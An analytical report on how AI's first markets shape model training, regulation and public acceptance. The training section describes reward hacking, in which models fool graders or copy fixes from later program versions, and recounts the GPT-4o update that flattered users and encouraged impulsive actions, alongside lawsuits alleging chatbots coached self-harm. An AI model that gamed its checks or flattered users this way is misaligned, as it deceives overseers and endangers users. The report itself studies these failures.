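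Bresnahan called AI use in the American economy "extremely deep and extremely narrow" at an August 2024 conference recorded in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Bresnahan said a couple of dozen companies had very impressive applications, and about 6% of companies had one that their management knew about. Predicting which advertisement people would click on was the most valuable problem to the companies that solved it, but Bresnahan would have chosen a different problem to solve first for economic growth.

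The economist Carol Corrado gave another reason for the slow spread. A company could copy a rival's prediction method almost for free, but it had to collect its own data to make the method work, and that was expensive.

Language models have removed much of this obstacle. A developer trains one model on an enormous amount of text, and a firm can then use it by describing a task in ordinary words. Bresnahan had suggested that easier access might help AI as windows and icons helped the personal computer, which became far more useful in the 1990s once almost anyone could operate one. By October 2026, about a quarter of American firms used AI, up from 6%, though part of the increase comes from a broader survey question. AI use is no longer confined to a couple of dozen companies and their imitators.

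The OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* finds that generative AI appears to have the defining features of a general-purpose technology, including the ability to prompt further inventions, though productivity gains may take time. Brookings' *Generative AI at the crossroads* adds that generative AI resembles the microscope, because it can make research more efficient.

Advertising probably sped up the development of these later models. It made Google rich enough to pay for years of AI research, and in 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gamers similarly funded the development of graphics chips, which turned out to be good at training AI. This looks like another of Bresnahan's inversions, because neither advertisers nor gamers were trying to produce a chatbot.

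Bresnahan's point about digital transformation has held up better than his description of AI as narrow. The sectors that already used the most software still lead, and most firms that use AI have not changed how they operate. Coding agents could now make the transformation cheaper, because much of it consists of replacing old software. The best evidence so far comes from the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot, but both belong to software companies, which had the least to change.

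## How are today's main uses shaping what AI learns to do next?

Programmers, who spend more on AI than any other users, could influence later models in four ways. Their payments give AI developers a reason to do research on programming, and their use produces feedback and data. AI developers also build tests and training tasks around the work these customers pay for, and engineers design chips and software for the most common uses.

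### What revenue pays for

Developers aim new models at paying work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) has the headline "A new standard for professional work". Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI about the training material that AI developers buy. One founder said developers care most about what is valuable and what they can measure.

Each developer's purchases also fit its customers. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that code is central to Anthropic's purchases. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train an agent that browses and shops for ChatGPT users. But the influence could run the other way, since a model that is already good at code attracts programmers. Probably both happen and reinforce each other.

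Programmers also have more use for the best model. In a sample of Claude conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. An AI company that wants to charge more for its next model therefore has good reason to make it better at programming.

Mathematics suits the way developers now train models. This explains why they put so much early effort into the subject better than revenue does, since few customers pay for proofs.

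### Training on checkable tasks

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a computer adjusts it according to its scores. With a checkable task, this takes four steps:

1. **Attempt.** The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug, and an environment, which is a simulated workplace where it can run code or click buttons. It tries the same task many times, and chance makes the attempts differ.
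2. **Automatic check.** A grading program runs the tests or compares the answer with the correct one.
3. **Reward.** Each attempt gets a score, for example 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. **Update.** The training software changes the numbers inside the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts.

A common method compares each attempt's reward, *r*, with the average for the group, *r̄*:

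*A* = *r* − *r̄*

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each success gets +0.75, which makes the model more likely to repeat it, and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success.

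Each attempt a model makes in training needs grading, which gives code and mathematics a large advantage. A computer can test 64 bug fixes for almost nothing. If a lawyer charged $50 to grade a draft contract, grading 64 drafts of one contract would cost $3,200, and the model would need to practise on many more contracts.

The check must also be reliable. Suppose 5% of attempts solve a task and the grader wrongly passes 10% of the others. About two-thirds of the rewarded attempts would then be wrong, and the model would learn to fool the grader. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named it as a top concern. In coding too, some models have found the fix for a bug by looking at a later version of the program.

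Programmers have also left behind a large supply of ready-made tasks, while in most other professions someone has to write the tasks from scratch. Kourabi and Patel describe a project called SWE-rebench, which started with about 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and all the failing tests passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks, each with a working grader. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source.

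### What developers pay for practice

Estimates of spending on environments vary widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave the total below $500 million. The larger figure was only under discussion, and may have covered more kinds of environment.

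Firmer evidence comes from the revenue of Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training tasks. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, an annual rate of more than $1 billion. About two-thirds of the revenue goes to Mercor's contractors, who include lawyers, doctors and writers. These sums are small next to the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on computing power for research in 2026.

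Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that a single task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. Coding is still a major source of demand, but demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records is growing fast. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

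### Which occupations the tests cover

Developers use benchmarks to decide what to improve, so AI can remain weak at tasks the benchmarks leave out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for agents with official descriptions of American jobs and found that the benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computing and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of workers. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used a similar method on 29 benchmarks and found at least some coverage for 208 of 923 occupations.

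| Field | Share of its work that is digital (Wang and colleagues) | Share of benchmark examples (Wang and colleagues) | Share of its occupations with some coverage (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 38% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 34% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% | 71% |

Law looks neglected in one column and well covered in the next because the two sources count different things. Wang and colleagues count examples, and programming has far more of them than law. Mercor counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions, and it limited how many benchmarks could come from any one field. The official list has only seven law occupations, and five of them count as covered.

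Wang and colleagues think researchers choose work that is easy to specify and grade, rather than work that employs the most people or pays the most. Mercor finds that benchmark coverage rises with an occupation's total wages. For example, benchmarks cover many tasks done by lawyers but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Both could be right if researchers first look for work they can grade and then favour the larger markets within it. Mercor also estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. It calls its results provisional, and it sells tests and training tasks, so it benefits when people worry about gaps.

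Programming may not be ahead only because it is easier to check, since office work scores almost as high on how easily AI could learn it. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had an AI model score 17,951 official job tasks on how easily reinforcement learning could teach them. They gave physical tasks a score of zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office and administrative work 53.2, business and finance 50.4, and construction 7.6. Data entry clerks scored highest, at 76. Two other AI models gave very similar rankings, though all three could be making the same mistakes.

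If the scores are roughly right, AI can be taught office work almost as easily as programming, so the ease of checking code can't fully explain programming's large lead. Programmers' spending probably matters too, as do the huge stock of ready-made coding tasks and AI developers' existing ability to judge code.

### What happened when OpenAI trained on thumbs-ups

Consumers spend much less on AI than programmers do, but there are far more of them to give feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

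OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings may have helped make ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much each change contributed.

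A useful training signal can do harm if it gets too much weight. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The numbers are invented, but whenever the main reward favors the honest answer and users' ratings favor the flattering one, giving ratings enough weight will lead training to reward flattery.

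OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. None of its checks before release tested for flattery, and the automatic tests it did run had good results. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but this trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-ups. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

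The update reached all users on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. It then promised to test for flattery before each release, to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let some users volunteer for early testing of new versions.

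This is strong evidence that consumer use can change a model's behavior, but the change lasted only a few days because the fault was obvious and OpenAI still had the old version. A weaker tendency to agree with users might have gone unnoticed and carried over into later models.

Developers can also learn from how people work. Kourabi and Patel report that user data helped the coding-tool companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models with far fewer resources than the leading developers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a news report that Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents for office work. The first users of a tool may therefore supply examples for training later models to do the same jobs.

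Users also adapt to the models. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after accounting for the task, model, country and type of use. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it, so the effect of experience could be smaller than this.

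### Chips and software

*The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best one. Researchers had the main ingredients of today's neural networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran such networks slowly. Graphics chips suited them much better. In one of Hooker's examples, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

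Neural networks are now the dominant use, and companies design chips for them. A new method that needs different calculations starts at a disadvantage, because it runs slowly on these chips and nobody will build a more suitable chip until someone shows that the method works. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, whose calculations ran poorly on existing hardware.

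Companies now design some chips for particular uses of AI. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for reading very long inputs, and named large-scale coding and video generation as its main purposes. But such a chip could also help a lawyer's AI read thousands of pages of evidence. Hardware is therefore more likely to lock in a technical approach, such as the transformer, than to keep AI focused on its first customers.

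The software that connects a model to files and tools can matter a great deal too. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports success rates from 6.9% to 27.0% on the same 183 training tasks across four such programs. A field without good connecting software could easily look like one that AI can't handle.

Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies as AI takes over more of software development. Whoever controls the models, tools and knowledge needed to produce software would gain influence over every industry that relies on it. This seems plausible for countries and companies that lose the ability to make software themselves. However, the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot suggest that AI also makes it cheaper to replace old software.

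### How far do the skills transfer?

Developers' early focus on code and mathematics matters little if skill in those fields carries over to everything else. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

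Training problems usually have known answers, but mathematicians had failed to solve this one for more than 160 years. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that skills can transfer from exercises to new discoveries. It is much weaker evidence of transfer beyond mathematics, because a computer could still check the result. Alpöge also guided the approach, at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

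Games offer some evidence of wider transfer. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Almost no customers pay for AI to play such games, so revenue can't explain this ability directly. But games give clear feedback, and developers may have trained the model on similar ones.

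Transfer looks much weaker when answers cannot be checked automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test's 92 pairs include only judgments they felt strongly about. The paper estimates that human experts would match these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

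Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results suggest that large gains in mathematics and coding brought little or no gain in this kind of judgment. They don't prove that newer models have become worse judges, because with only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

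*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different method. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers by human researchers in four areas of AI. The models were better at finding the broad directions that people worked on than at turning them into the concrete approaches that people chose. The comparison measures how closely AI matches a research community, so a brilliant proposal that no human had thought of could score badly.

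Everyday use may show the same problem. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Mowshowitz also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's view, based partly on other users' reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

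### Would a different first market have produced different AI?

Evidence that AI's first market had a lasting effect on its abilities would have to come from tasks that are easy to check but that developers neglected because their first customers didn't need them. AI's poor research judgment isn't such evidence, because developers would have found research judgment hard to score even if they had sold mainly to hospitals.

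Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model how such neglect could last. Whenever AI does a task, it produces data that improves its later performance on that task. In simplified form, AI's productivity at a task is *D*^*η*, where *D* is the amount of data so far and *η* sets how much additional data helps. Another number, *σ*, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task's output in place of another's. AI does a task with twice as much data

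2^(*ησ*)

times as much. Suppose *η* is 0.5. If *σ* is 3, AI does the task 2.8 times as much, so its lead in data grows. If *σ* is 1, AI does it only 1.4 times as much, and the other task catches up. Early use therefore has a permanent effect only if *ησ* is above 1, which means that people readily switch to whatever AI already does well.

That result assumes that data about one task is useless for any other. If skills can transfer through a chain of related tasks, AI in the model eventually takes over nearly all work, regardless of where it started. But this can take a very long time, and a few data-rich sectors may change quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. If the stock of machines doesn't grow, the share of tasks left to people falls more and more slowly. If that share were 10% after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would take another 90 years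 to reach 1%.

Developers could shorten the delay by buying training tasks for work that lacks early customers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink count about 10,000 official job tasks that are not physical. Buying 100 training tasks for each, at an assumed $1,000 apiece, would cost $1 billion, or about 5% of OpenAI's expected spending on computing power for research in 2026. Training on them would cost another $2.4 billion, at the $2,400 per task that Barber and Denain cite. A leading developer could afford this, so a lack of early customers shouldn't long delay AI's progress on office work that can be checked. Spending is less likely to help with work that nobody knows how to grade.

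The two views lead to different predictions about where AI will lag. If the first uses have a lasting effect on what AI does well, it should remain worse at work that few customers pay for, even when that work is easy to check. Examples include the work of court clerks and legal secretaries, and that of power plant operators, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate as far more teachable than measures of current AI ability would suggest. If general models erase the effect of the first market, AI should do these jobs about as well as it does similar work for larger markets. It would then lag mainly in physical work and in work where good feedback is rare or takes years, such as choosing research projects, managing people and raising a child's long-term achievement at school.

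The second view seems more likely to be right about digital office work, because training tasks are cheap to make and developers are already moving beyond code. A good way to check would be to write an evaluation of court clerks' work and give it to a new model before anyone has built training tasks for that work. The results could then be compared with the model's performance on lawyers' work of similar difficulty.

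## How do early uses shape the rules on AI?

The first uses of AI strongly influence the rules for particular products, because lawmakers and regulators mostly respond to AI they can see people using. Early uses have much less influence on the newest rules for AI developers, which mainly address harms that haven't happened yet.

Early uses can affect the law in at least four ways. Lawmakers take up visible harms first, since a parent's testimony at a hearing usually moves a bill faster than a forecast does. Agencies that already regulate a sector tend to act early, because they have staff and permit systems and don't need to wait for a new law. Companies that built or adopted AI early lobby to protect their position. And the legal categories lawmakers write for the first uses can stay in force long after people find other uses.

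Companies sometimes lobby for rules as well as against them. Suppose a child-safety rule costs any chatbot company $5 million to follow. A company with 500 million users pays one cent per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users pays $50, so the large company may welcome the rule. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and warns that early rules can lock in early designs.

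### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new product has a 10% chance of causing harm that would cost 8. A rule that prevents the harm costs 1 today, but 12 once millions of people depend on the product. Adopting the rule today isn't worthwhile because its expected benefit is only 0.8. Waiting doesn't help, because even if the harm turns out to be real, the rule will by then cost more than the harm.

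But suppose the government could spend 0.3 today to keep down the cost of a later rule, for example by making sure people have alternatives to the product. If the later rule then cost only 3, this spending would save 5 whenever the harm was real. The expected saving is 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 spent.

Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma of control were to keep several technical options open and to choose technologies that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often cite the dilemma without engaging with this part of his work. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, almost the opposite of how electricity companies built nuclear power stations.

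The dilemma is milder for AI models than for reactors, because a developer can replace a model quickly. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But the habits, businesses and laws that develop around a model are much harder to replace.

Dickinson argues instead for writing few new rules and relying on general law. In his view, new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, even though existing law on fraud, contracts and injuries usually covers the harm. Chatbots are a good test of this view because American states have tried both general law and new statutes.

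### Chatbots and children

School districts were among the first authorities to act on ChatGPT. Los Angeles blocked it on school networks in December 2022, less than two weeks after its release, and New York City did the same in January 2023. The main worry was cheating. New York lifted its block that May, so at least one early rule had little lasting effect.

A more serious harm led to the first state laws. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its character-playing chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought a similar suit against OpenAI.

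California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots (SB 243) that October. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide. If a company knows that a user is a child, its chatbot must also remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that technology companies had opposed. He argued that it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

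The California law shows how hard it is to define a category of chatbot by its use, since a teenager can start with a homework question and be confiding in the same chatbot an hour later. The law covers chatbots that are capable of meeting a person's social needs, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. The words "capable" and "only" probably bring a general assistant under the law even if its developer never meant it to be a companion, so the definition handles changes in use fairly well.

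Some school districts returned to bans in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A school district can impose such limits quickly because it already controls its classrooms and devices, but it can't stop students from using chatbots at home for homework or companionship.

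State attorneys general can sue over the design of the product itself. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped them plan violent attacks. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

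OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, not just one company. That request is reasonable, but such policies would also suit OpenAI because it has already paid for many of the features they might require.

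The states still have to prove their claims. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them will come to harm whatever it tells them, so the number of tragedies can't show whether ChatGPT makes such harm more common. Conversation records are better evidence about a particular case. OpenAI's admissions about the flattering GPT-4o update may also help the states, but only with conversations from the few days it was in use.

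These suits partly support Dickinson. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), and none of them needed a new law on AI. States have already won $942 million from Meta with similar claims. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years, whereas California's law requires precautions beforehand. Both responses began with the same visible harm, so early use determined which problem states addressed, whether they used existing laws or passed new ones.

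### Driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses human drivers, also issues permits for driverless cars. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, which left Waymo with one fewer competitor.

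On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the construction incident involved no collisions or injuries.

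Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

The DMV was clearly responding to particular failures rather than average risk. That can be sensible, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose human drivers crash equally often everywhere, and Waymo's cars crash five times as often as humans in 1% of their miles but 87% less often in the rest. Waymo's cars would still crash 82% less often overall. Freeway construction zones could be one of the places where they do worse than humans. Waymo has only offered freeway rides to the public since November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles probably came from ordinary streets. All of Waymo's cars also run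 much the same software, so a fault found in one car is likely to affect many others.

The restriction could still lead to deaths. Some passengers will now travel by freeway with a human driver, and if Waymo's freeway record resembles its average, more of them will be hurt. Nobody will be able to identify the people hurt because of the restriction, whereas a video of a robotaxi passing the police spread widely online. The DMV had good reason to act on a recurring fault, but a regulator that responds only to visible failures will tend to be too strict with a technology that is safer on average.

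The DMV kept the restriction narrow. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo can still use city streets and that the freeway ban will last only until the company corrects the problems. But the ban also affected Waymo's operations well beyond California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been running on freeways in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and stopped in all of them. The regulator in the state where a company does much of its early business can thus influence what it does elsewhere.

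### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most commercial AI systems did one job, so the proposal sorted systems by use. It banned some uses, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Chatbots had to meet only light transparency rules.

General-purpose AI didn't fit this scheme because a system without a specific purpose can't be assigned to a risk category (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed excluding such systems unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose. Under the draft text, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), selling one "should not,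 as such, trigger any of the requirements".

ChatGPT probably made the EU's rules on general-purpose AI stricter, but lawmakers were already considering such rules when OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. Member states had been debating general-purpose AI before the release, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* points out. The Council of the EU, which represents them, adopted a position with a new section on it on December 6, and governments can't negotiate a text like that in six days. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and Volpicelli's (2023) Politico article, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, is still the popular account of what happened, but it is too simple.

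Companies lobbied throughout. Cyprus Mail's *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023) reports that large technology firms tried to keep their products out of the high-risk category. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Apple, Ericsson, Google and SAP signed a letter in support, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Most of this lobbying came from technology makers, so it is weaker evidence about early adopters such as banks and hospitals.

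The negotiators reached a compromise that December after 36 hours of talks. The final Act kept the older categories based on use, including the list of high-risk uses, and added a chapter on general-purpose models with a category based on capability. Developers have extra duties if a model falls into this category, called "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

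In 2026 the EU amended the Act again through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council of the EU announced final approval on June 29 (*Artificial Intelligence*). The table shows the current timetable, taken mainly from the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
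| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse images; rules on marking AI-generated content for systems already on sale |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision |
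| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (16 months later than planned) |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (a year later than planned) |

The high-risk uses that lawmakers worried about in 2021 will be the last to come under the EU's AI Act, well after the general-purpose models they added later. This is partly because the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026.

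Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. This is a little harsh, because the amendment also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's direct scope. But the amendment kept the Act's basic categories, as we would expect if early categories tend to persist.

The new ban on sexual deepfakes is the clearest case of a visible harm changing the Act. CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules* links the EU's focus on child protection with the misuse of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make explicit images of children and celebrities. The Commission originally proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to reduce the burden on companies. The ban took effect about a year later, long before the rules on hiring or credit.

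Even the category that lawmakers added for general-purpose models may already be too narrow. ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins, and people might misuse such a model to develop biological weapons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3 seems to fall into a gap in the rules, partly because of how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models by whether they produce language, or turn text into images or video. These criteria describe the products that were popular when officials wrote the guidelines, and they fit a protein model badly, however dangerous it might be.

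### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on the safety of advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House said in December that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews.

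The accord applies to developers, whatever their customers do with the models, so early uses explain it poorly. If they had driven it, we would expect commitments about chatbots for children, or perhaps about coding agents, the most lucrative use so far. Nvidia's signature is especially hard to explain by early uses, because the company mainly sells chips and its products have not featured in the lawsuits over chatbots. At most, harms from early uses made voters and politicians more willing to listen to other concerns about AI.

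Expected dangers explain much better why the accord focuses on developers. If the worry is that a future model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, it makes little sense to begin with hospitals or law firms, because only the company that trains the model can check it before anyone else uses it. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk rest on the same reasoning, so the accord is not unique.

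Politics best explains why the commitments are voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration with the same fears but a different view of business could have asked Congress for a law. Politics may also explain the timing, five weeks before the midterm elections, though that could be a coincidence. The companies had their own reasons to sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence.

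The accord could still create an early category that lasts. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. A law that copied it would suit an industry in which six large American companies do most of the work that people worry about. It would work less well if the next dangerous model came from a start-up, or from a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download.

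## How do early uses shape public acceptance?

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more, and their views depend heavily on what it is used for. Most expect AI to help medical research, for example, but most oppose a data centre near their home. There is little evidence that using AI makes people accept it. Far more people fear job losses from AI than have so far lost jobs to it.

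### What the newest surveys found

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular. Since then the overall figure has barely moved, but concern among adults under 30 has risen from 42% to 55%.

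Other surveys also lean negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a separate Pew survey, found that people were more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves (31% negative, 23% positive). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that overall views of AI did not change significantly between spring and summer. The table adds a Quinnipiac poll from Roser's comparison, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026).

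| Dates in 2026 | Adults | What the survey asked | Negative | In between | Positive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–23 | 5,119 | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| March 19–23 | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% | – | 34% | Roser |
| May 4–11 | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% | Gallup |
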